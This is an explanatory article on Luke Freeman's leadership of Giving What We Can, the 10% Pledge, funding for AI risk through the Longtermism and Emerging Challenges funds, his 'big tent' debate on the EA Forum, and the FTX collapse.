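# Luke Freeman on effective giving and AI risk

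## Who is Luke Freeman, and what is effective giving?

Luke Freeman is an Australian effective altruist who led Giving What We Can (GWWC) from July 2020 to October 2024. GWWC promotes a public pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Freeman worked in marketing and technology start-ups before GWWC, and afterwards joined Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works mostly on AI safety policy. Most of his public work has been about giving rather than AI.

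Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. The organisers of EAGxAustralia, the movement's annual conference for Australia and Oceania, summarise it as the question of how we can use our resources to help others the most. Some people use their careers to do this, but many more use their money. Effective giving means donating a meaningful share of one's income to the charities that seem likely to do the most good with it.

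Donors then have to choose a cause area, a broad problem to work on. An introductory slide deck from Giving What We Can offers a choice of global health (6 million easily prevented child deaths a year), animal welfare (60 billion farm animals raised a year) and risks to humanity, with nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence as the examples. AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, through misuse or through systems that escape human control. It is often discussed alongside longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists count the people who would never live if humanity died out, so they tend to rank such risks very high. But people can worry about AI without being longtermists, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive today. The University of Oxford (2022) noted that some GWWC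 members favour charities that protect the long-term future from existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or lasting prospects.

### Freeman's argument for giving

When the ticketing entrepreneur Josh Ross interviewed Freeman for GWWC's podcast, in *Luke Freeman with Josh Ross* (2021), Freeman put more weight on the choice of charity than on the size of the gift. He said that most people could at best give ten times more than they do, but could easily give 10 to 100 times more effectively. The gap in effectiveness persists because charity has no working price signal. Anyone would notice if one coffee cost $4,000 and another cost $4, but donors pay for something that strangers receive and rarely learn what each result cost. A charity that achieves little can therefore carry on for as long as its donors keep giving, whereas a start-up runs out of money if it has no customers.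 For this reason, Freeman advised busy people to rely on charity evaluators, such as the American organisation GiveWell, which estimate how much good a charity does per dollar.

Freeman also cited research showing that happiness rises with the logarithm of income, which means that doubling anyone's income adds about the same amount of happiness. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds about as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000, but the extra $100,000 could instead double the incomes of ten people earning $10,000. This argument applies to money transferred from richer to poorer people, if none is lost on the way. It doesn't help compare bed nets with research on pandemics or AI, because nobody can count the results of that research beforehand.

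Ross also raised the standard worry that this reasoning never stops, because if $1,000 does more good abroad, so does the next $1,000. Freeman answered that people who give everything away burn out and then give nothing, so they should give an amount that is meaningful and that they can keep up. He suggested 10% for people with means and at least 1% for those on the way there. This practical answer relies on a judgement about human motivation and does not address the moral argument, and Freeman did not claim that it did.

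Freeman did not think that giving should replace work. In a question-and-answer thread in June 2023, he agreed that nobody should turn down a well-suited job on an important problem to donate at an ordinary pledger's level. But he complained that other central EA organisations had gone so far in favouring work over giving that they hardly talked about giving. He argued that for many people, donating will be both their main connection to the movement and their largest contribution.

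### How the 10% Pledge works

The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill founded GWWC at Oxford in 2009, with 23 members. It now runs a donation platform, assesses charity evaluators, and recruits people to take the 10% Pledge, its main product. GWWC defines the pledge in *What is the Pledge?* as a public promise to give at least a tenth of lifetime income wherever it will do the most to improve other people's lives. The commitment runs until retirement, and pledgers may count wealth as well as income.

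Ten per cent of an $80,000 pre-tax salary is $8,000 a year, or about $667 a month. GWWC's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* recommends using pre-tax income where donations are tax-deductible and accepts post-tax income where they are not. If tax took $20,000 of that salary and donations to the chosen charity were not deductible, the pledger could give $6,000 a year instead.

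In *The 10% Pledge*, GWWC estimates that giving about $200 a month to charities recommended by GiveWell could save a life every two years, or one life per $4,800. At that rate, the person earning $80,000 would save a little over three lives every two years by giving $8,000 a year. No such estimate exists for donations to AI safety.

The pledge's rules are deliberately loose. Pledgers choose where to give, and according to *Clarifying the Giving What We Can pledge*, even an advocacy or lobbying group that is not a registered charity can qualify. Because the pledge covers lifetime income, a pledger may skip a year and give double the next. The pledge is not legally binding. EA Funds' *Pledge Information* describes it as a voluntary commitment enforced only by the pledger's conscience, and sets a lower rate of 1% of spending money for students and unemployed people. The 10% figure is a compromise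 between an amount that is significant and one that many people can manage, with the Jewish and Christian tithe as a precedent.

By September 2026, 11,222 people in 118 countries had taken the 10% Pledge, according to Giving What We Can. Another 1,650 had a Trial Pledge, which lets them choose a smaller share and a fixed period. Twenty-two had taken the Further Pledge, under which people give away everything above an allowance they set.

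### From start-ups to Giving What We Can

Freeman left school at 15. Rowing at state and national level made it hard to attend class, and he found he could enter university early through entrance exams and bridging courses. He supported himself with freelance web design. In the interview with Ross, he traced his interest in giving to those years, when he had his own income and was shocked to learn how large it was compared with most people's worldwide. He discovered GiveWell in 2011 and began giving along effective-altruist lines around then.

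Freeman studied media and communications, wrote a thesis on deliberative democracy and voting reform, and once ran for parliament. Giving What We Can's staff profile, *Luke Freeman*, lists four young technology companies where he worked on growth: Positly, Sendle, TuShare and Coviu. He did marketing on Sendle's initial team. He co-founded Positly, which helps researchers recruit and manage study participants, and was its chief executive in 2019, according to Product Hunt's *Luke K. Freeman*. This background is unusual in a movement whose leaders tend to come from philosophy, economics or the sciences, as Freeman has remarked.

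Freeman took the 10% Pledge in 2016, as member number 1,560, and became active in the EA community the same year. His work there was voluntary and mostly organisational. He helped lead the Sydney group and organised two EAGxAustralia conferences. He also joined the board of Effective Altruism Australia, which raises money for global health charities and supports the local community. He was its chair by December 2021, when he was introduced as such on the podcast Aussie Firebug. Freeman told Ross that the charity had just had its biggest year, passing on about $4.2 million to effective charities. Michael Noetel, an academic who works partly on AI governance, has since taken over as chair.

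GWWC was well known in early 2020, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which it belonged to, had invested little in it between 2017 and 2019, and its website had lost features. Julia Wise, who had led GWWC since 2017, said that it deserved more time and attention than she could give it. She remembered Freeman from a workshop on making EA groups more welcoming, where most people had come to listen but he was sharing what the Sydney group had tried. Giving What We Can (2020) announced his appointment on 21 July.

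### The record, 2020 to 2024

New pledges tripled in Freeman's first three months compared with the same period in 2019, according to *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* (2020), which Max Dalton, then CEA's executive director, wrote with the new head of EA Funds. Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal variation, since people give and pledge most around the end of the year. But the base was small. Only 528 people took the 10% Pledge in 2019, an average of about 130 a quarter.

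Sam Harris, the host of a very popular podcast, took the pledge during the same period, in September 2020, and brought it to a large audience. Dalton and his co-author thought Harris and the movement's general growth partly caused the rise, but they were still inclined to credit a significant share of it to the two new directors. Neither was neutral, since Dalton ran the organisation that had hired both directors and his co-author was one of them. But they knew the operation well and volunteered the other explanations themselves.

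Freeman says GWWC roughly doubled the number of 10% Pledges over four years. The published counts support this. GWWC had 4,454 members at the end of 2019. In *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (2025), Aidan Whitfield of GWWC's research team puts new 10% Pledges at around 1,200 a year from 2020 to 2022, then about 600 in 2023 and 900 in 2024. Ignoring people who withdrew, the total would be roughly 9,500 by the end of 2024.

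If sign-ups had stayed at 528 a year, the total would have reached about 7,100 pledges, some 2,400 fewer than it did. That difference is a crude measure of everything that changed after 2019, and a new leader was only one of those changes. The movement around GWWC boomed and then slowed, while GWWC itself went from a part-time concern to a staffed organisation with its own budget. It spent $61,000 in 2020 and planned for $246,000 in 2021. By mid-2023 Freeman was trying to raise about £2.4 million to keep it running until March 2025.

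New pledges per year fell by about 40% between the two periods that Whitfield compared. He attributes this partly to slower growth in effective altruism as a whole and partly to GWWC not making pledges its focus until early 2024. Freeman had told supporters that the target for 2024 was 10,000 pledgers, and GWWC reached it in August 2025, under his successor. New 10% Pledges rose by 24% in 2025, according to *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation*. The recovery could reflect badly on Freeman's last two years, or it could be the result of a strategy that began under him, and the totals are consistent with both. If the bad year of 2023 was mostly due to the wider movement, it seems fair to credit the movement with a good part of the 2020–2022 boom too.

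Pledges are also promises, so it is harder to measure how much money people actually give. Whitfield found that only about 30% of pledgers were still recording donations with GWWC five years after they started. Recording is optional, so some of the others may still be giving, but surveys of people who had stopped recording found no meaningful evidence that most of them were. His best guess is that the average pledger donates $100,000 between pledging and retirement, compared with the $240,000 they would give over thirty years at $8,000 a year. After discounting for time, gifts to less effective charities and donations people would have made regardless, he credits GWWC with about $15,000 per pledge.

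The donations are also very uneven. In the 2023 thread, Freeman reported that fewer than 1% of donors gave about half of the money GWWC had on record. One rich donor's change of mind can therefore affect the total more than a year with a thousand new pledgers. Freeman still defended the half that came from ordinary donors, arguing that they give more steadily, whereas large gifts surged in 2021 and fell sharply in 2022 and 2023.

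Whitfield estimates that each dollar GWWC spent in 2023–2024 brought $6 to highly effective charities, down from $30 in 2020–2022. Some of that fall comes from stricter methods, and some from the one-off expense of separating from Effective Ventures, the charities that had legally housed GWWC. The rest is a real decline in cost-effectiveness, since annual costs were about two and a half times as high and fewer people were signing up. Under the most sceptical assumptions throughout, the return was 90 cents per dollar, which Whitfield thinks is very unlikely because it requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction.

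So Freeman took over a neglected organisation and left a much larger one, and the timing of the first surge strongly suggests that he had some part in the growth. Nobody can measure how much, because GWWC had one director at a time and there is no comparison group.

### Leaving

The board of Giving What We Can (2024) announced on 10 September 2024 that Freeman would step down as global chief executive on 3 October. It praised his judgement and the "tremendous growth" in the pledge's reach, though such praise is usual in farewell letters. Sjir Hoeijmakers, a longtime colleague, had already become interim head, and the boards made his appointment permanent in November.

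In his own letter, Freeman wrote that the previous 18 months had been challenging for GWWC. With the separation from Effective Ventures complete, he saw a choice between redoubling his efforts for another three to five years and handing over to someone with fresh energy. He was ready for a change, "potentially something more object-level". In EA usage, that means working on a problem directly, whereas GWWC raised money for others to do so. If he stayed in philanthropy, he wanted to go deeper on one topic. He also planned to reassess which causes to focus on, but did not say which he favored.

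## Where does AI risk fit among the causes Freeman promoted?

Under Freeman, GWWC presented AI risk as one worthwhile cause among several and let donors choose. It sorted its recommendations into three cause areas: global health, animal welfare, and a third covering AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Effective altruists call this worldview diversification, which means spreading resources across causes favoured by different plausible moral and empirical views.

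Part of the reason was persuasion. Freeman said in *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer thread from that June, that people feel empowered when they hear that if they care about one problem, they can donate to a particular charity. He thought it demoralises people to be told instead that a single problem matters most and only a very unusual person can solve it, and that this message also makes the unusual person harder to find. He didn't say which problem he meant, though the description resembles how EA groups have recruited for AI safety research.

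Offering several causes made it harder for GWWC to fund its own staff. Freeman said that many funders place less value on money GWWC raises for causes outside their own worldview, so a funder who cares only about AI risk sees little value in an extra dollar for bed nets.

Giving What We Can also acknowledged weaknesses in the third cause area. In its *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, Alana Horowitz Friedman and the researcher Michael Townsend warn that unsafe AI could end civilisation, and they recommend technical and policy work to prevent this. But they call this cause area the least tractable of the three and list reasons donors might choose another. Nobody can test whether a project prevented an extinction, and some donors care less about future people or doubt that the future will be especially large or good.

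GWWC stopped assessing individual charities in 2016, so for catastrophic risks it steers donors towards funds, which are pools of money that specialist grantmakers distribute. The case for using specialists is stronger for catastrophic risks than for bed nets, since the field changes quickly and donors can't check the results themselves. GWWC kept the same overall balance among causes after Freeman left. *GWWC's 2025 charity recommendations* (2025) listed six options in global health, two in animal welfare and two in catastrophic risks.

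### The Longtermism Fund

In August 2022, Will MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book that many effective altruists expected to bring longtermism to a wide audience. Townsend, Sim and Kit (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* that some new longtermists could change careers, but that donating would be the simplest way for perhaps most people to contribute. GWWC therefore set up a fund with Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. Freeman was running GWWC at the time, but his colleagues wrote the published case for the fund.

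Donors paid in through GWWC's website, Longview chose the grants, and GWWC explained them to the public. Organisations could not apply. Longview relied on its own and other funders' research, and it preferred groups whose work ordinary donors could understand or that would benefit from many small supporters. The announcement's two examples in AI were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches systems that stay under human control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies policy. Donors who wanted to back less conventional work could already give to EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individual researchers and new projects.

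Nuño Sempere, a researcher who commented on the announcement, suspected that the best opportunities would be too hard to explain to the public. Townsend partly agreed, saying that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants might do more good per dollar. But he thought that plenty of good work was easy to explain, and that Longview could refer the stranger proposals to other funders. Sempere also pointed out that none of the fund's managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. Townsend replied that outside experts would inform grants in those areas.

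AI received the largest share of the money from the start. In the first round, described in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI got $70,000 of $175,000. The later figures come from Longview Philanthropy's published grant lists.

| Grants | Total | Clearly for AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $175,000 | $70,000 | 40% |
| 2023 | $732,000 | $430,000 | 59% |
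| 2024 | $1,293,000 | $733,000 | 57% |

The shares are approximate because other funders contributed to some of these projects. The 2024 figure counts only the grants to six European civil society groups that helped draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Two more grants that year paid for placing technical experts in government and for advice on biosecurity and AI policy. Including them would raise the share to 80%. AI also dominated the six grants of 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025).

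The founders hoped that in the best case the fund would grow as GiveWell had, which by then was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the fund had granted only a little over $3.5 million in four years, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the notice announcing its closure in 2026.

### Why GWWC renamed the cause

GWWC renamed its third cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". Some effective altruists suspected that organisations were dropping longtermist language to protect their image. Townsend denied that this was GWWC's motive. He said that the new name covers both longtermists and donors who mainly want to protect people alive today, and that GWWC was still willing to recommend projects that only a longtermist would find worthwhile.

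Townsend worked for GWWC, so he wasn't neutral. But he said he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see the wider movement retreating from it, which makes it less likely that he was hiding a similar retreat at GWWC.

By November 2023 Longview had also renamed its fund the Emerging Challenges Fund. GWWC stopped writing the fund's reports that month so that it could judge the fund more impartially. Townsend (2023) then recommended it in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*. GWWC also created its own Risks and Resilience Fund and split the money equally between Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. GWWC's impartiality was still limited, because Townsend had helped announce the Longview fund he was evaluating, but GWWC disclosed its role in creating that fund.

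The grounds for the recommendation were modest. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says that Longview had solid processes for finding good grants, that these generally worked as intended, and that the research team knew of no clearly better option.

Giving What We Can did not use the new name consistently. In 2026 its website menu listed "Existential risk" with the tagline "Protect future generations", while its recommendations still used the newer label.

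### What Freeman said about AI up to October 2024

Freeman said very little about AI itself in these years. In the June 2023 thread, he invited questions about his views on EA's disputed topics, but nobody asked about AI. His remarks there concern longtermist giving in general, which includes most donations to AI safety. He agreed with other EA leaders that longtermist giving was riskier than other giving, had few good evaluations, and was harder to make recommendations about.

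Freeman also worried that longtermist projects could accidentally do harm. When someone asked for the best reason to think GWWC was bad for the world, he replied that it was one of the safer projects in the movement and that he often worried much more about longtermist ones. By harm he meant making things worse, rather than just wasting money that could have done good elsewhere. He gave no examples. A common example in AI safety is research meant to make systems safer that also helps developers build more powerful ones.

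Freeman was open to work on these risks. In the same thread, he suggested that policy research on climate and existential risks might suit countries such as Australia and Germany, while research on local poverty made more sense in India or the Philippines.

He mentioned AI more directly when he announced his departure from GWWC in September 2024. He thanked GovAI for tackling existential risks, alongside a malaria charity and an animal welfare charity. He also thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, "who challenged me to fear an AI apocalypse". That sentence was a tribute to the movement's range, and it ended with an animal advocate who had helped Freeman "learn to love shrimp". He didn't say how likely he thought such a catastrophe was, how soon it might come, or whether it mattered more than malaria or factory farming.

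### Where Freeman and his colleagues gave

Freeman first donated to global health, and later to some animal welfare as well. From about 2017 he gave the vast majority of his donations to organisations that promote effective giving or effective altruism, often for audits, legal fees and other costs that few donors want to cover. When GWWC's staff published their giving for 2023, Freeman gave three reasons for this focus. He was happy to fund things other donors found unattractive. He liked the leverage, because a dollar spent on promoting giving can bring in more than a dollar for charity. He was also very uncertain about how to divide money between worldviews, and liked that these donations could support all the ones he found most plausible at once.

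This last reason is the closest Freeman came to a personal argument for spreading money across causes. GWWC estimated that every $1,000 given to it in 2023–2024 would bring in $6,000 for effective charities. The weakness of the argument is that other donors decide where that $6,000 goes, including how much goes to AI, and they may divide it very differently than Freeman would.

He also listed nine other recipients in 2023. Most work on global health or animal welfare, including charities that reduce lead poisoning and provide vitamin A. The Long-Term Future Fund was the only one that mainly supported work on risks such as AI. Another recipient was Good Ancestors Policy, the Australian group he later joined, where he had already held a leadership role. He didn't publish the amounts, so the share that went towards AI is unknown. He and his wife also planned to leave bequests to a mix of GWWC's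 cause-area funds, reasoning that a fund is more likely than a single charity to remain a good choice for years.

Lucas Moore, who coordinated GWWC's work with similar organisations abroad, gave a clearer ratio. He planned to split his remaining 2023 donations, probably three to one, between GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which supports global health, and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. A pledger who split $8,000 this way would give $6,000 to GiveWell and $2,000 to Longview. At GWWC's figure of $4,800 to save a life, the $6,000 would save a little over one life. If Longview divided the $2,000 in the same proportions as its 2023 grants, about $1,170 would go to AI, or 15% of the total donation.

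Their colleagues chose differently. Townsend was mostly saving his money for unusual opportunities, and otherwise expected to give mainly to the Risks and Resilience Fund. Fabio Kuhn, a software engineer, gave half of his donations to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity that does no AI safety work, partly because he worried that people would train AI on present-day attitudes to animals and so lock those attitudes in.

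### Should one donor support several causes?

People usually defend spreading donations on three grounds: moral uncertainty, diminishing returns and the different values of donors. They support different conclusions.

Townsend illustrated moral uncertainty with a donor who thinks there is an 80% chance that longtermism is right and a 20% chance that animal welfare is the most important issue of our time. To maximise expected value, the donor would give everything to the option that does the most good on average, given those odds. Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability. The parliament might compromise by sending $6,400 of an $8,000 donation to the Long-Term Future Fund and $1,600 to animal welfare. Townsend noted that the difference between the two approaches becomes much less clear when philosophers try to formalise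 it.

Diminishing returns are a good reason for a movement, or a billionaire, to fund several causes. The best projects in a field tend to get money first, so each further million achieves less. But $8,000 is far too little to use up the good opportunities in global health or AI safety, so diminishing returns give an ordinary donor almost no reason to split it. Because donors have different values, GWWC is justified in offering a choice of causes, as Freeman did, but each donor could still choose just one. The main remaining argument for dividing one person's donation is moral uncertainty, and that argument requires giving up the simple rule of maximising expected value.

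The obvious objection is that AI risk outweighs every other cause, even without longtermism. At $4,800 per life, $1 billion given to health charities would save about 208,000 people, if the charities could spend that much equally well. The same amount spent on AI safety would match this if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.0026 percentage points, since about 8 billion people are alive. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction would be enough. Anyone who thinks that AI poses a serious risk to humanity, and that money can noticeably reduce it, will find this argument hard to resist.

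However, nobody knows whether a given billion dollars meets even that threshold. Freeman's worry about accidental harm matters a great deal here. Suppose that out of ten equally powerful projects, five lower the risk, four raise it and one does nothing. Their combined benefit is a tenth of what it would be if all ten worked, so each would need ten times the effect to compete with health charities. If the harmful projects outnumbered the helpful ones, more money would raise the risk. Freeman didn't make this calculation or apply his worry to AI, but the possibility of accidental harm is a better reply to the objection than diminishing returns.

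On balance, the objection holds for donors who trust their grantmakers to tell helpful projects from harmful ones. They should give mostly to AI safety, and a split like Moore's would be insurance against being wrong. Donors without that trust can reasonably choose bed nets even if they think AI is the bigger problem.

The related argument that other causes hardly matter if powerful AI arrives within a few years is much too strong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade. That lowers the life expectancy of a child saved from malaria today by at most about a tenth, so the donation that saved the child keeps at least 90% of its value. If AI instead brings a cure for malaria in the 2030s, children still need bed nets until then.

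Short timelines do weaken the case for projects that need decades to work, such as campaigns to change how people treat animals. They also weaken the case for the giving Freeman preferred, because GWWC's pledgers are supposed to donate until they retire. If the world changes beyond recognition in ten years, many of those donations will never happen or will come too late to affect how AI turns out. Freeman didn't discuss this when he explained his donations in 2023.

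### What small donors can do about AI risk

Even a donor who is convinced about AI may wonder whether $8,000 matters in a field with very rich funders. If a small donor pays for part of a project, a large foundation may contribute less to it. Townsend and colleagues accepted that this would often happen, but they didn't consider it a serious problem, because the foundation could spend the money on something else. The small donor would in effect be adding to the foundation's budget, which is fine for anyone who shares its priorities. Townsend and colleagues also pointed out that good projects still lacked funding. The Future Fund, a large longtermist grantmaker, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round.

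Small donors can also offer independence. The European groups that worked on the AI Act's code of practice needed money quickly and needed to show that they didn't depend on any single interest group. Longview could meet both needs from its public fund. This is the best example of small donations doing something that one large donation could not, but it shows only that the money was useful. Nobody has measured how much the groups changed the code or whether the code reduces AI risk.

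A pledger giving $8,000 could cover some grants alone. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund paid a researcher $6,000 for a month-long review of the literature on how language models learn from examples in their prompts, and what this means for safety. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* gives this grant as an example of where donors' money might go.

Still, large donors provide most of the money. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025, while its public fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people. Longview closed the fund the next year because running it well took sustained attention and Longview's strength lay in advising major donors. The Long-Term Future Fund also closed after its managers decided to step back. They explained in *Closing the LTFF* that people had donated because they trusted those particular managers. EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund,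 which mainly supports technical safety and governance. The new team expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and wants to build up enough organisations to use it.

GWWC still recommends its own Risks and Resilience Fund, but since these closures it has had no outside fund for AI risk to recommend. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), GWWC approached eight possible evaluators, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready to be assessed. The shortage of evaluations that Freeman described in 2023 had got worse. GWWC lists the Transformative AI Fund on its website but won't assess it until early 2027. Until those results are in, it expects to hold at least part of what donors have given to its own fund since October.

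## What did Freeman mean by a "big tent", and what did the FTX collapse test?

Freeman published his best-known post about effective altruism, *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)* (Freeman, 2022), on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 20 May 2022. It argues for keeping the movement a "big tent", meaning one with a wide range of views rather than a large or fast-growing one. He didn't define the term at first, which caused much of the argument in the comments.

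The urgency came from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, due out that August. Freeman thought the people it drew in would form first impressions that were hard to change. He expected them to wonder who effective altruists were, whether to trust them, and what a newcomer could do straight away.

Freeman thought the movement could unite around either a fixed set of conclusions about the world or a commitment to using reason and evidence to do the most good. He expected a movement united by shared conclusions to be smaller and easier to coordinate, but also easy to dismiss as a bunch of nerds who had read too much philosophy. He thought a movement united by the commitment would be bigger and harder to organise, but he bet that it would achieve more.

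Freeman's main evidence was one conversation. A new GWWC member who had started helping to run a local group left an EAGx conference feeling "discouraged and embarrassed". The member didn't earn enough to count as "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate) and had no plan to drop everything and work directly on a problem. The experience had "poisoned" their interest in EA.

Freeman wanted the movement to keep presenting itself as a question, stay committed to several worldviews, make the first step easy, praise the good things people do, and avoid seeming dogmatic or elitist. He called organisations like GWWC "shop fronts", and said GWWC was steering first-time donors towards larger charities with a track record and leaving speculative small grants to foundations. He said none of this meant lowering standards or avoiding strong and unintuitive claims.

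AI appears in the post only as an example. Freeman imagined a student telling their parents about an AI policy fellowship that an EA group had recommended. The parents look up effective altruism and are so pleased that they donate. He reasoned that people are less likely to make unusual choices when their family and friends disapprove, so even a movement that wanted only a few highly skilled recruits should care what everyone else thinks of it.

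### Thomas Kwa's objections

The most popular reply came from Thomas Kwa, who had helped build EA groups at two universities. Kwa took "big tent" to mean a bigger movement, which would have to spend more effort on less committed people. The movement had few people able to do outreach, so this would take effort away from things like AI safety courses at top universities and workshops for people ready to change careers. Some newcomers from a broader audience would do a great deal, but he expected the average newcomer to have less impact.

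Kwa also thought praising low-impact acts was misleading. Freeman had suggested in a footnote that local groups might give blood together. Another commenter, Kevin Lacker, cited an estimate that one blood donation is worth about 1/200 of a year of healthy life. Kwa replied that a malaria charity could buy a full year of healthy life for around $100, which makes the donation worth about 50 cents. In Kwa's view, celebrating it to draw people in would distort what members really believed.

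Kwa's best point was about honesty. If someone asks whether volunteering at an animal shelter has a high impact, he thought an effective altruist should explain why other options almost certainly do more good, and shouldn't invent doubts to avoid looking dogmatic. More than 100 popular causes have as much merit as animal shelters, so the movement couldn't give each of them even 1% of its resources. Refusing will look dogmatic to some people, however polite the refusal is. Kwa said the same of elitism. Over 80% of EA funding came from billionaires, and the movement recruited at top universities because it thought this did the most good.

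Freeman replied that he cared much more about how the movement treated people who had already turned up than about recruiting new kinds of people. He agreed with Kwa's answer about the animal shelter and said he wouldn't call such volunteering "EA". But he objected to treating generous people purely as raw material for a predetermined career. He thought this drove good people away and made effective altruists look like "slimey salespeople".

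Freeman admitted that he should have defined his term, and he added a definition to the top of the post. Kwa accepted that he had misread it, and he softened his complaint that some of the recommendations were "applause lights", meaning phrases that are easy to cheer but mean little. He also agreed that supporting several worldviews can be the best policy for someone who is very uncertain.

They still disagreed about how confident the movement could justifiably be. Kwa thought it could already identify people with higher expected impact and should weigh every hour of outreach accordingly. Freeman doubted that anyone knew well enough which actions were best. Kwa was right that Freeman had not considered the tradeoffs, though the least demanding part of Freeman's advice, being kind and honest to a newcomer who disagrees, takes almost no time or effort. A bigger weakness, as another commenter,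 Jamie Harris, noted, was that the post gave hardly any evidence for its claims. The example of one unhappy conference-goer shows that the problem existed, but not how common it was.

### Would an open question attract more people?

Freeman's prediction that the question-based movement would be larger also met resistance from a commenter called T3t, who pointed out that history has many large, fast-growing groups devoted to fixed conclusions and few devoted to careful reasoning. Freeman agreed that a movement for AI safety or animal welfare alone might well outgrow EA. He was worried about a movement that advertises a question and then hands newcomers the answers, which he called a "bait and switch". He described a movement's impact as the size of the community and its allies, multiplied by their quality, minus the damage done by opponents. People who feel misled reduce the size and may join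 the opponents, while a group where everybody agrees loses quality.

This is a better argument than the one in the post because it doesn't depend on open-minded movements growing faster. Sophia, another commenter, suggested that fixed conclusions might help a movement grow faster at first but limit how large it could eventually become. Nobody in the thread had data to test this.

Max Dalton, who was still running CEA, agreed with Freeman about keeping EA a question but drew the opposite conclusion about its size. He wanted the movement to grow by perhaps 30% a year, because reasoning well together is hard and new members have had less practice. He was happy for a community of donors who simply followed the advice of charity evaluators to grow by more than 200% a year, and hoped that GWWC would become that community. In five years, 10,000 people would become about 37,000 at 30% growth and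 2.4 million at 200%.

Freeman answered that CEA didn't control the rate, because nobody was going to tell MacAskill to stop promoting a book, or tell Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's newest billionaire donor, to stop backing political candidates. He supported Dalton's aim of an exceptionally careful core, but feared that choosing its members too narrowly would leave it without critics. He thought the most useful critics were deeply involved people who disagree with those around them and still feel welcome.

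This was partly personal. In the June 2023 Q&A thread, Freeman said he had sometimes felt out of place among graduates of top universities and among people who held firmly to one narrow worldview. He had concluded that in such cases the community should change and that he should help change it.

### The dispute over longtermism

Much of the disagreement about range was about longtermism. In the months before MacAskill's book came out, members argued over whether EA had become little more than longtermism, and the answer depended on whether they looked at grants or at teaching materials. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied about 60% of the movement's money in 2021. Global health received more of the foundation's grants than any other area, with AI risk second. But AI took up almost 46% of the pages on causes in an earlier edition of the movement's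 handbook, and three of the five sections on causes in its introductory course were about longtermism. The teaching materials are better evidence for Freeman's concern, because he was worried about newcomers, who see the course long before they see a table of grants.

Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on growing the longtermist community, proposed a different solution in a memo written in July 2022 and published the next year as *EA and Longtermism*. Zabel (2023) argued that people recruiting for work on existential risk should talk more about the risk itself and less about EA or longtermism, because many capable people might want to prevent an AI catastrophe without accepting either philosophy. Her main doubt was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though this had become less true by 2023.

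Zabel's plan is quite compatible with Freeman's, though it sounds like the opposite, because Freeman had also recommended developing specialist fields without branding them as effective altruism. If AI safety recruits under its own name, people can work on it without accepting a whole philosophy, and EA groups have less reason to push every newcomer towards it. But EA could lose many of its most active members to the new field.

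By 2025 this seemed to be happening. MacAskill (2025) observed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things as well as people can.) Some people were content to let EA fade, while others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill proposed that EA should instead help society through the transition to advanced AI, including by working on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems and the use of AI to seize power. He suggested that these and other newer topics should make up at least 30% of EA courses, and that the AI transition should take up about half of the movement's online debate.

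MacAskill, like Freeman, wanted EA to start from principles rather than a list of causes. CEA had adopted the same language, although its chief executive expected AI safety to remain the most featured cause, according to a summary of the 2024 talk *Three journeys for effective altruism*. MacAskill complained that talk of principles could become an excuse for keeping the old causes. This is a fair challenge to defenders of a big tent, because a movement committed to a question has to be willing to change its answer. But giving one subject half the debate would make it harder to convince newcomers that the question is still open.

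Freeman and MacAskill differ more clearly about appearances. MacAskill thought that EA had become too concerned with its brand after FTX collapsed, and that EA would be controversial whatever it did. Freeman's post was largely about first impressions. He wanted them to be accurate rather than spun, but a movement that follows his advice has to keep thinking about how it looks.

### The collapse of FTX

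FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. It went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that FTX's Future Fund had awarded $160 million in grants by September 2022. The fund's leaders resigned together, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of those grants.

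The movement had been expecting about 85% of its future funding from two sources, so losing one was a disaster. The collapse also ruined the public introduction to effective altruism that Freeman had been preparing for, since many people were first hearing of the movement because of a fraud, three months after MacAskill's book appeared.

In his exchange with Kwa, Freeman had used Bankman-Fried as an example to argue that people should be less confident about which choices are best. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had once doubted that Bankman-Fried should earn to give, and Freeman thought that steering him into a grantmaking job would probably have been worse. The collapse of FTX ruined this example, but it supported Freeman's argument for less confidence.

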